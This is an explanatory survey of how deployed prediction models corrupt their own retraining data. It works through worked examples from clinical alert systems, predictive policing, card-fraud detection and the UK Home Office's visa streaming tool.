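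The way engineers reset the threshold helps explain this. Suppose the model flags the 20 highest-scoring patients out of 100 survivors. If clinicians adopt all these answers, the records show only 80 survivors. Engineers who want a false positive rate of 20% then lower the threshold until the model flags 16 of those 80. It still flags the 20 patients whose labels changed, so it now flags 36 of the 100 actual survivors. With the next batch, the figure would be about 49. The order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, hasn't changed. This example uses only the newest data, whereas the simulation also included the original, correct labels, which would slow the effect.

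A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examines what speeds or slows the growth. It defines error amplification as a process in which a model's errors corrupt future labels and updates reinforce those errors, until the model predicts its own outputs instead of the truth. The experiments used data on incomes and credit risk as well as the intensive-care records, and most assumed full adoption.

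The choice of threshold and model strongly affected performance over time. The threshold that initially best balanced missed deaths against false alarms had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, did worse at first but better in the long run. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much more than simple logistic regression, even though it performed better when the labels were clean, because it had enough capacity to learn the false labels in detail. Its AUC also fell, so although AUC can stay stable during the loop, it doesn't always.

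The frequency of updates made little difference if the engineers kept all the old data. If they trained only on a recent window, more frequent updates did more damage, because the original labels soon dropped out. In the 2020 simulations, too, refitting on the past year alone was among the worst options, even though earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record system.

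Adam and colleagues compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where operators corrected a random half of the errors, with a model that had a 10% rate and no corrections. Both put about the same number of false labels into the first update, but the model with human corrections degraded much less afterwards. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate by removing only borderline errors, leaving the most confident ones, while an operator can remove errors of any kind.

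Both studies used simulated clinicians, who accept or reject false alarms by chance. Real clinicians would catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In the simulations, operators' decisions can also spread the model's false alarms, but they never improve its correct answers or catch the deaths it missed. The simulations are good evidence of what retraining does with a given stream of false labels, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a real hospital would produce those labels.

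### When operators improve on the model

Operators also have information that a model lacks, and retraining can pass on their corrections as well as their oversights. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) presents a model that allows for both.

A firm releases a model, and its staff use the model's advice to solve problems. Each problem has a correct answer, but finding it would cost too much, so the firm treats the staff's decisions as correct and trains the next model to match them. The staff then work with the new model, and the cycle repeats. Sühr and colleagues call the quality of an answer its utility. Utility depends on how close the answer is to the correct one, so the firm can't observe it.

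The central idea is the collaborative characteristic function. For a model of a given quality, it gives the average quality of the decisions that people make with that model's advice:

quality of decisions = quality of model + δ

The term δ is the operators' contribution. It is positive if they improve on the advice and negative if they make it worse. It can differ between two models of equal quality, because one model's errors may be easier to spot.

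A graph can show this loop, with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of the assisted decisions on the vertical axis. A curve shows how good the staff's decisions are for each level of model quality, and the 45-degree line marks the points where the two are equal. The loop starts at the first model's quality and goes up to the curve. If the next model copies the staff's decisions perfectly, it has the same quality as those decisions, so the path moves across to the 45-degree line. These steps repeat until the path reaches a point where the curve meets the line.

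If the curve is on or above the line everywhere, quality never falls from one version to the next, and if it is on or below the line everywhere, quality never rises. In both cases, this continues until the process reaches a stable point. A continuous curve that lies partly above and partly below the line has at least one stable point. If it has several, the first model's quality can determine which one the firm reaches.

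Suppose, for example, that a rising curve lies above the line for models below 60%, below it between 60% and 80%, and above it again between 80% and 95%, where it crosses for the last time. If one firm launches a model of 78% quality and another launches one of 82%, their first products would be hard to tell apart, but the first firm's model will fall towards 60% while the second's rises towards 95%.

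The adoption model can be plotted the same way. Plotting the next false positive rate against the current one gives a straight line with slope *a*, which meets the 45-degree line at *e*/(1 − *a*). With full adoption, the two lines are parallel and never meet.

In practice, a new model copies its operators imperfectly. If it performs worse than they do, the firm's performance may decline even though its staff improve on every version. The model can also inherit its operators' biases. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where crowds label medical data, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that neural networks detected rare events better after researchers had adjusted the crowd's labels for bias.

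### The knapsack experiment

To estimate part of such a curve, Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem because it is hard for people but has a known best answer. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. Quality was the value of the chosen set as a share of the best possible value.

Each of 1,408 people completed ten problems. The researchers excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the back button, which left 1,289. Some worked alone, and others saw a suggested solution from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%.

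People who worked alone under the same bonus scheme reached 90.9%. Those with advice of 72% quality reached 89.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and those with advice of 92% quality reached 92.6%. Neither poor nor good advice changed the results much, and a 20-point gain in the model's quality went with a gain of only about 3 points in the participants' results.

Because participants improved so much on the weaker models, a simulated firm could start with a poor model and recover quickly. If decision quality follows a straight line between the results for the weakest and best models, a 72% model leads to decisions of 89.4% quality, a model trained on those decisions leads to about 92.2%, and quality levels off just under 93% with further retraining. Sühr and colleagues put the stable point near 92% because participants' improvement on the best model was too small to distinguish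 from zero. They tested no model above 92%, so the location of the stable point is uncertain.

Participants also sometimes submitted the worse of two solutions, their own or the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. The resulting loss was larger with the better models. Always submitting the higher-value solution would have raised the stable point.

Bonuses had no detectable effect. Participants who received none scored 89.7%, and those who received 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% scored between 88.6% and 90%. But the experiment varied the bonuses only among people working without advice, so it can't show whether money makes people check advice more carefully. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect in the carbon dioxide experiment, which did test this.

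Paying people to check may have a more basic problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that bonuses for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because people can rely on nearly perfect suggestions without effort. Suppose a worker must expect to earn at least 10 pence for checking a case to be worth the effort, and checking always reveals an error if there is one. A bonus of £1 per error found is enough if one answer in ten is wrong, but the bonus has to be £100 if one in a thousand is wrong.

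The most serious limit of the knapsack study is that its models never learned from the participants. The researchers trained all six on optimal solutions to save money and avoid running the experiment in successive rounds, so the models' mistakes didn't come from people. In a real loop, a model would inherit the mistakes people tend to make, and the same people would probably be bad at noticing them. The estimated curve and its stable point could then be lower than in this study. Sühr and colleagues found that models trained afterwards on participants' answers ranged widely in quality, but they acknowledge that such models would be unlikely to follow the same path.

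The task also makes correction easier, because most people do well without help and can immediately see the value of a solution, whereas a radiologist can't tell right away how good a diagnosis is.

### Why the firm can't tell

The loop corrects errors when operators remove more of them than each round adds. In the adoption model, the false positive rate falls only while the false alarms that operators reject, (1 − *a*) × current rate, exceed the new errors, *e*. With *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, the same operators will improve a model with a rate of 70% and worsen one with a rate of 5%, and both models will end up at 50%.

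Operators are most likely to remove errors if they have information the model lacks, form their own view, and can disagree without much extra work. Errors compound when operators tend to miss the same things as the model or accept its answers without reading them.

A firm that scores its model only against its operators' decisions cannot directly see how often the model is wrong or how often operators accept its errors. Suppose a model with a false positive rate of 50% reviews 1,000 truly negative cases and flags 500. Operators with an adoption rate of 0.9 accept 450 of these flags, which enter the records as positive, and reject 50. The records now contain 550 negatives, of which the model flagged 50, so its measured false positive rate is 9%. If the true rate is instead 10% and the adoption rate is 0.5, the model flags 100 cases and operators again reject 50, but the records contain 950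 negatives, so the measured rate is 5%.

The firm sees 50 rejected alarms in both cases, although one model is five times worse than the other. The counts match because rejections balance new errors at any stable point. With full adoption, the records would show no false alarms, while the actual false-alarm rate would rise with every update.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much such a score can overstate a model's performance. In the experiment, 410 annotators assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups who didn't see suggestions from the language model GPT-4 chose 40% of the themes it had suggested for the same excerpts. Groups who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%.

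The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels, but the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, an open model, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The content of the labels also changed, with the theme "basing decisions on data" appearing 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

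The model's answers were identical when it scored 0.47 and when it scored 0.79, but a team that saw such a rise between two versions would probably conclude that it had built a much better model. Because the task was subjective and had no independent answer key, Schroeder and colleagues couldn't establish whether the suggestions had made the labels better or worse. A firm that has only its operators' decisions can't establish this either.

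## When acting on an alert changes the outcome

An accurate label can still be misleading training data for the next model. For example, a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a nurse answers the alert, a doctor starts treatment and the patient recovers. The hospital correctly records that the patient did not deteriorate, but the prediction was also right, because the patient would have got worse without the alert. Such a prediction is self-defeating, because acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps bring about the outcome, as when doctors withhold treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis and the patient dies.

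Both lead to contamination bias, the error in retraining data that occurs when a model's alerts have changed the recorded outcomes. The direction of the error depends on whether staff respond to a predicted bad outcome by doing more for the patient or less.

### Correct alerts that look like false alarms

On the ward in the earlier example, the model flags 135 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those would deteriorate without extra care. Suppose staff act on the alerts and prevent 12 of the 40 deteriorations.

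| | If nobody acts | After staff act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 40 | 28 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 95 | 107 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 855 | 855 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 11% |

The model is the same in both columns, and 12 patients are better off in the second, yet every measure of the model's performance in the table is worse. If *v* is the positive predictive value, *s* is the sensitivity and *e* is the share of true alerts after which staff prevent the outcome (here 12 out of 40, or 0.3), then:

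recorded positive predictive value = *v* (1 − *e*)

recorded sensitivity = *s* (1 − *e*) / (1 − *s e*)

If staff prevented every deterioration that the model flagged, both figures would be zero. Every alert would look like a false alarm in the hospital's records, even if the alerts and the treatment were excellent.

The distortion can be large even when the model changes care for a fairly small share of patients. In one simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. This shifted measured sensitivity by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%.

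Acting on alerts does not change the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who stay well. Of the 865 patients whom the model did not flag, 98.8% stayed well in both columns. The same paper proves that this share stays correct as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. That condition fails if nurses spend less time with unflagged patients because they assume these patients are safe.

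### What a retrained model learns

Suppose that the model can distinguish only two groups of patients, the 135 it flags and the 865 it doesn't, and that similar patients arrive every year. In records from before its launch, 30% of the first group deteriorated, so the model predicts a 30% risk for that group. The hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 25%.

After a year of alerts, only 28 of the 135 patients deteriorated. A model retrained on that year alone estimates their risk at 21% and raises no alerts, so 12 more patients deteriorate the following year. The next retraining uses data from that year without alerts, so the estimate returns to 30% and the alerts start again. Keeping the old data only delays the loss of alerts. With the year before launch and one year of alerts, the estimated risk is 25.2%, which is just enough to keep the alerts on. Another year of alerts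 lowers the estimate to 23.7%, and the alerts stop.

Engineers can keep the sensitivity at 80% by resetting the threshold, but then false alarms increase. The records now contain 38 deteriorations, so the new model has to flag about 30 of them, and the original flagged group contains only 28. The other two or so have to come from the 865 patients the model considers low-risk. If it can't tell those patients apart, it has to flag about 208 of them to find those two, which raises the false positive rate from 10% to 32%.

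A real model could partly rank the remaining patients, so the increase would be smaller, but the cause would be the same. Successful treatment removes mostly easy-to-predict deteriorations from the records, so the difficult ones make up a larger share of the rest.

### Simulations with 130,000 admissions

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues measured such effects using intensive care records from 130,000 admissions to two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version is *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023).

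The simulations of retraining and of building a new model changed the labels in two ways. When a model correctly predicted a bad outcome, the simulation sometimes changed the record to show that the patient had avoided it. Vaid and colleagues call the probability of this change the effective intervention rate (*e* in the formulas above), and they tried values from 0.05 to 0.75. They also assumed some neglect, so the retraining simulation gave a bad outcome to 1% of the patients correctly classified as safe. They always set the threshold to give a sensitivity of 90%.

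| Scenario | Loss in the final version |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death, once | 9–39% of its specificity |
| Building a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8–15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | 1–28% of their effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that a model does not flag, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The losses are relative, so a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a 39% loss.

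Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods, used each model in the period after the one it was trained on, and then retrained it with the altered labels. At an effective intervention rate of just 0.05, one retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the ward example.

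These losses may come mainly from the assumed neglect rather than from prevented deaths. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect on care, 0.48 at an intervention rate of 0.05 and 0.41 at a rate of 0.5. Specificity therefore fell by 12 points at the lower rate, but by only 7 more when ten times as many deaths were prevented. The neglect could explain this pattern because it stayed at 1% whatever the intervention rate.

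A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%. Preventing 5% of the 90 flagged deaths changes four or five labels from death to survival, and neglect that kills 1% of the 396 survivors the model cleared changes about four the other way. The neglected patients reduce the model's performance more because it gave them low scores. To keep its sensitivity at 90%, it must now catch some deaths among patients who look healthy.

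Using one model can also damage the data for training a different model. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a system that helps doctors prevent the injury also prevents some deaths. In the Mount Sinai records, 404 of the 1,074 deaths used for training occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Using the kidney injury model removed 18 of these deaths from the training data at an effective intervention rate of 0.05, and 185 at a rate of 0.5.

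At the higher rate, the new model's AUC was 0.83 instead of 0.86, and its specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A team that checked only the AUC would have seen little wrong. This time the model overestimated risk. Vaid and colleagues point out that the damage can accumulate, because hospitals may also have models for sepsis, pneumonia and other conditions that lead to death.

The third scenario uses two models at once, without retraining. If doctors act on a warning about a patient's kidneys, the patient's condition changes, and a prediction of death based on the earlier measurements is out of date. The simulation counted such predictions as invalid. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, 118 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 of the death predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962.

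Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct. At the 75% rate, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death, about the same as if 25% and 30% of the predictions, respectively, had been discarded at random. This measures how often the models' information goes out of date. It doesn't show that the outdated predictions were wrong, since a patient may remain at high risk of death after a change in kidney treatment.

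Vaid and colleagues also tried to repair the training data for the first two scenarios, either by dropping patients whose care a prediction had changed or by adding an input that identified them. Neither method restored the specificity of the model that predicted death when it was retrained. For the new model built after the kidney model, the repairs helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates but made no noticeable difference at high ones.

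These problems mainly affect predictions of future events. If a model identifies an existing tumor on a scan, treatment can't change that label, because the patient already had the tumor when the scan was taken.

### The estimate for CHARTwatch

Vaid and colleagues recommended that developers simulate their updating strategy at each site, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. Colacci and colleagues ran such a simulation for CHARTwatch at St. Michael's, after estimating how often its alerts prevented an outcome.

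Their survey of 100 consecutive alerts suggests why this might be rare. Clinicians may have learned little from the alerts they had expected, and they were probably less inclined to act on those they disagreed with. The remaining 30 alerts seem the most likely to have changed a patient's care, but some of those patients would have recovered anyway and others were probably too ill for treatment to help. Colacci and colleagues judged that an effective intervention rate of 10%, with the model catching 70% of the outcomes, best represented CHARTwatch.

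In simulations, any one retraining changed CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Five retrainings that each lowered AUC by just under 2% would together lower it by nearly 10%. Vaid and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the decline came early and that performance then levelled off.

The higher intervention rates in the New York and Boston simulations explain only part of the difference in how much AUC fell. At the lowest rate that Vaid and colleagues simulated, interventions prevented 4.5% of deaths (5% of the 90% that the model flagged). The CHARTwatch estimate implies that staff prevent 7% of outcomes (10% of 70%). The first simulation prevented a smaller share of outcomes, but its AUC fell much more, by nearly 10% after one retraining.

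Neglect is one likely reason, since Colacci and colleagues report varying the intervention rate, sensitivity, model type and retraining frequency, but not neglect. The patients also differ, because those in intensive care are sicker than those on a general ward. The most striking losses in the other study are in specificity, which can fall a long way while the AUC barely changes. A change of less than 2% in CHARTwatch's AUC could therefore still mean noticeably more false alarms.

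The 10% estimate is uncertain. CHARTwatch's alerts had a positive predictive value of 27% in use, so 100 alerts would typically include about 27 patients who went on to have the outcome. A rate of 10% would mean that staff had prevented the outcome in about three more. Three out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%, even if the reviewers could tell exactly which outcomes the alerts had prevented. Colacci and colleagues presented the work as a poster, which gives much less detail than a full paper.

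The 10% estimate also seems low given the 26% fall in unanticipated deaths that Unity Health Toronto reported. If the alerts caused the whole fall and the model flagged 70% of these deaths, staff must have prevented about 37% of the flagged ones. Both figures could be right, because the survey covered a broader set of outcomes, including transfers that doctors might not have wanted to prevent. But contamination could then be much higher than 10% for a new model trained only to predict unanticipated deaths.

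Colacci and colleagues found that removing every patient who had an alert but no recorded outcome might reduce contamination. On the example ward, this would remove the 12 patients whom staff saved and all 95 genuine false alarms. The only flagged patients left in the data would be those who deteriorated, so a model trained on that year alone would learn that such patients always deteriorate. Including older records would weaken this effect. Removing only the 12 would be better, but the hospital can't tell from the outcomes which patients they are.

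### Prognoses that confirm themselves

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) warns of the opposite loop. It describes a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients. Doctors give those patients palliative care instead of trying to cure them, and their deaths reinforce what the system has learned.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. ECMO can keep people with failing lungs alive, but it takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications. The hospital in the example therefore decides not to offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

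A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore excludes the patient from ECMO, and the patient dies. Other transplant patients are excluded for the same reason. When engineers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%.

The original 9% could be an accurate average and still be the wrong number for the hospital's decision about who should get ECMO, because the model combined patients who had it with patients who didn't. Suppose the early records contained 50 such patients who had ECMO and an otherwise similar group of 50 who didn't, and the only survivors were 9 patients who had ECMO. Overall survival would be 9%, but survival with ECMO would be 18%, well above the hospital's limit.

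A hospital with too few ECMO machines might still be right to give them to other patients. That choice should depend on how much ECMO improves each patient's chance of survival, which the hospital can't tell from a low predicted chance alone. The patient could be someone whom no treatment can save, or someone who will almost certainly die without ECMO but might well live with it.

Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to correct by retraining than self-defeating ones. On the ward, the model stopped flagging patients, more of them deteriorated, and the next records showed that they had been at risk. In the ECMO case, no transplant patient receives the treatment, so no new record can show that it works. Even if the technology improved enough to save half of these patients, the hospital's model would keep predicting 0%. That prediction is a stable point in the sense of performative prediction,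 because retraining on the hospital's own data always produces it again.

### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful model's accuracy can stay the same or even improve, so a hospital cannot rely on a drop in accuracy to detect the harm.

In their example, a cancer center gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and limits radiotherapy to the patients with the best prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now treats the patients who benefit least from it.

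Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. The survival rates here are only illustrative:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises by 0.11. The AUC measures how well the model's scores separate patients who survive from those who die. Patients with fast-growing tumors already had lower scores, so when more of them die, the scores separate the two outcomes better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found increases of more than 0.1 in their own numerical experiments, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

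On the ward, by contrast, the model's AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.81 when staff prevent the 12 deteriorations, if we treat the alert as a score with two values. A manager who compared the two models by their change in AUC would keep the one that led to deaths and might withdraw the one that saved lives.

To interpret a change in AUC, one has to know who received treatment before the model arrived and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out all the combinations for a simple setting:

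| Who is treated now | Who was treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy center is in the first row and the ward is in the last, if we count only the extra care that follows an alert. The table assumes there are just two kinds of patient, doctors previously treated either all of them or none, and the mix of patients hasn't changed. Few real hospitals meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm after a hospital has used a model without proper testing, but don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

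The ECMO and radiotherapy cases are invented, so they show that the loop is possible but not how often it happens. The practice behind them is real, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer meant to keep doctors from overtreating patients expected to do badly.

They also proved a result about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, either the treatments didn't change or the changes didn't affect the outcome. A well-calibrated model must therefore lose some of its calibration if its use helps or harms patients.

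This loss of calibration can be a useful warning. At the cancer center, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive, and only 20% do. A change in the mix of patients could produce the same gap, but the gap would at least give someone a reason to investigate. If engineers respond by retraining the model on the new records, it will predict 20% and be well calibrated again, but the center will still be withholding a treatment that would save another 20 patients in every 100.

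## When alerts decide which cases are examined and recorded

The cancer center in the last example finds out which of its patients survive, but a bank may never learn that a payment was fraudulent unless someone investigates it. Labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to examine are called selective labels. When a model's alerts guide that choice, the alerts also limit what the next model can learn.

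Suppose a bank suffers 50 frauds with stolen cards and 50 with fake invoices. Its model flags 40 of the stolen-card frauds but only 5 of the fake invoices, and investigators check only what the model flags. If engineers count every unchecked payment as genuine, the training data will contain 45 fake invoices labeled as safe, and the next model will flag even fewer of them. Leaving unchecked payments out of the data avoids the false labels, but then the only fake invoices in it are the five that the old model already flagged.

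The same thing can happen when operators look at every case but look harder at the flagged ones. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applications each contain 100 false ones, and a tool marks the first group as high risk for no good reason. If officers read the first group closely and skim the second, they might find 80% of the false applications in the first and 20% in the second.

| | Marked high risk | Marked low risk |
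|---|---|---|
| False applications | 100 | 100 |
| False applications found | 80 | 20 |
| Recorded rate | 8% | 2% |

In the records, the first group now appears four times as risky as the second. The tool's recorded sensitivity is 80%, because 80 of the 100 known false applications came from the group it marked. Its real sensitivity is 50%, no better than marking half of the applications at random. The officers haven't accused anyone wrongly, so reviewing their refusals would reveal no errors. Automation bias would make things worse by adding refusals that the evidence didn't support.

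### Police patrols and the urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this loop using a simple model of a police force with one patrol and two districts. An urn starts with one red ball for district A and one black ball for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send the patrol to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

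Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. Days without an incident leave the urn unchanged, so only the sequence of incidents matters. The chance that *k* of the first *n* incidents occur in district A, in one particular order, is

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) possible orders. Multiplying this number by the probability of each order gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the value of *k*. After 99 incidents, district A is therefore as likely to have had 3 of them as 50. In the long run its share of patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the police never discover that the districts are the same.

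A longer history makes luck less important but preserves any existing imbalance. The long-run share follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. In the study's data, the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If crime in the two were equal, the first region's long-run share in an urn with those starting numbers would almost always be within about three percentage points of 62%.

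If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B, B supplies 52% of new incidents when it has half the balls in the urn, and 62% when it has 60%. B's share of new incidents is always higher than its share of the balls, so its share of the balls tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols, although it should get only 52% by their standard that police should be distributed in proportion to crime.

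But "eventually" can be a very long time, and for districts this similar, early luck matters far more than the drift toward B. If we ignore chance, the number of B balls grows as the number of A balls to the power of 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. B's share would be about 64% after 1,000 incidents and 77% after a million, and it would reach 90% only after some 35 billion.

Patrols converge on one region faster when crime rates differ more between regions and when older incidents count for less. PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities used, gave less weight to older incidents. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their model a 1% chance of being removed each day. They based the incident rates on estimated drug use in Oakland, with 3.69 incidents a day in one region and 2.82 in the other. The simulated patrols converged on the first region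 within 1,000 days, although a share proportional to its incidents would have been 56.7%.

Their correction is to discard some of what the patrols find. After each incident, the police draw a second ball and record the incident only if the two colors differ. If *x* is A's share of the balls, and λ is the chance of finding a crime in each district, the chances of adding a ball are:

for district A: *x* λ_A (1 − *x*)

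for district B: (1 − *x*) λ_B *x*

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is the same for both districts, so new balls are added in proportion to crime. For example, if A gets 90 of 100 patrols and both districts have a 10% crime rate, the patrols find nine crimes in A and one in B. Keeping 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 for each. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

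The correction requires knowing the chance that a patrol will visit each district. It can't help with a district that no patrol ever visits, and it would be hard to apply where dispatchers follow the program on some days and their own hunches on others.

### Crimes that the public reports

Police also hear about crimes from residents, who can call from a district that no patrol has visited. These reports should dampen the loop, and the urn model can estimate by how much. Let *w* be the weight the police give to public reports, with 1 − *w* for crimes that patrols discover. Every day, both districts add balls for reports, but only the visited one adds balls for discoveries. The first district's long-run share *x* then satisfies:

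*x* = λ₁[*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*] / (λ₁[*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*] + λ₂[*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)])

Solving this with the Oakland rates gives the following shares:

| Weight on public reports | Patrols sent to the first region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% (the correct share) |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports can't remove the error entirely. But in this model, equal weights reduce it from 43 percentage points to about 3, which gives the objection a good deal of support.

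The result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. Drug use, the crime in their simulations, rarely has a victim who would call the police. When they simulated PredPol itself instead of the urn, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reports. All of these results come from simulations, so they don't show how far patrols drifted in any real city.

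### Card fraud

In card fraud, customers report cases by disputing payments, much as residents report crimes by calling the police. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes the usual process, in which a payment with a high enough risk score goes to an analyst, whose findings return to the system as new detection rules or retraining data. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a design that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Each alert starts an investigation and supplies a label.

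Alerts determine which payments get prompt labels, and those labels shape later alerts, a dependence that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call the alert-feedback interaction. The other payments have no label until a customer complains, perhaps several days later. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements. Some frauds therefore stay in the data as genuine payments.

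Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its investigators can check 100 alerts, 40 of which are correct. The model has missed 60 frauds. If customers later report 45 of these, 15 will remain in the records as genuine, rather than all 60. This loop is weaker than the one in the patrol model without reports, but it still favors fraudsters who take amounts that people don't notice.

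The investigators' labels are recent, but they come from an unusual sample. In the example, 40% of the checked payments are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. The delayed labels cover far more ordinary payments but are out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' strategy uses both kinds of label. In the 2018 streaming design, engineers train one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combine the two with an adjustable weight. This keeps a few hundred recent labels from being outweighed by millions of older ones, which matters because fraudsters change their methods.

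According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), investigators take from a few minutes to several days to verify an alert, depending on its risk level, so some labels arrive later than others. If investigators start with the highest scores, a model retrained daily will learn first about the cases it was already most confident were fraud.

Checking the highest-scoring payments can still be a good way to train a model. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study of card payments in which this simple rule maximized learning and gave high precision, probably because fraud is so rare. In the example, 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every ten days, while 100 checks of alerts find 40 every day. But checking only alerts would miss a new type of fraud that gets low scores. The paper therefore recommends also choosing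 some cases because the model is uncertain about them, and letting experienced investigators search for fraud on their own initiative.

### The UK's visa ratings

The UK Home Office began using a "streaming tool" for visa applications in 2015. The tool rated each application green, amber or red based on answers to yes/no questions about the applicant, and an officer then decided whether to issue the visa. Bolt (2017), then the official inspector of the immigration system, gave figures for visit visas at the Croydon center in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

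| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Applications, January–February 2017 | Visas issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 49% |

Officers thus had about three times as long for a red application as for a green one. Managers had to review any decision to refuse a green application or approve a red one, and five managers had more than 3,600 of these to review in two months. No rule required them to review individual decisions that matched the rating, so a second person was unlikely to notice if an officer wrongly issued a visa to a green applicant.

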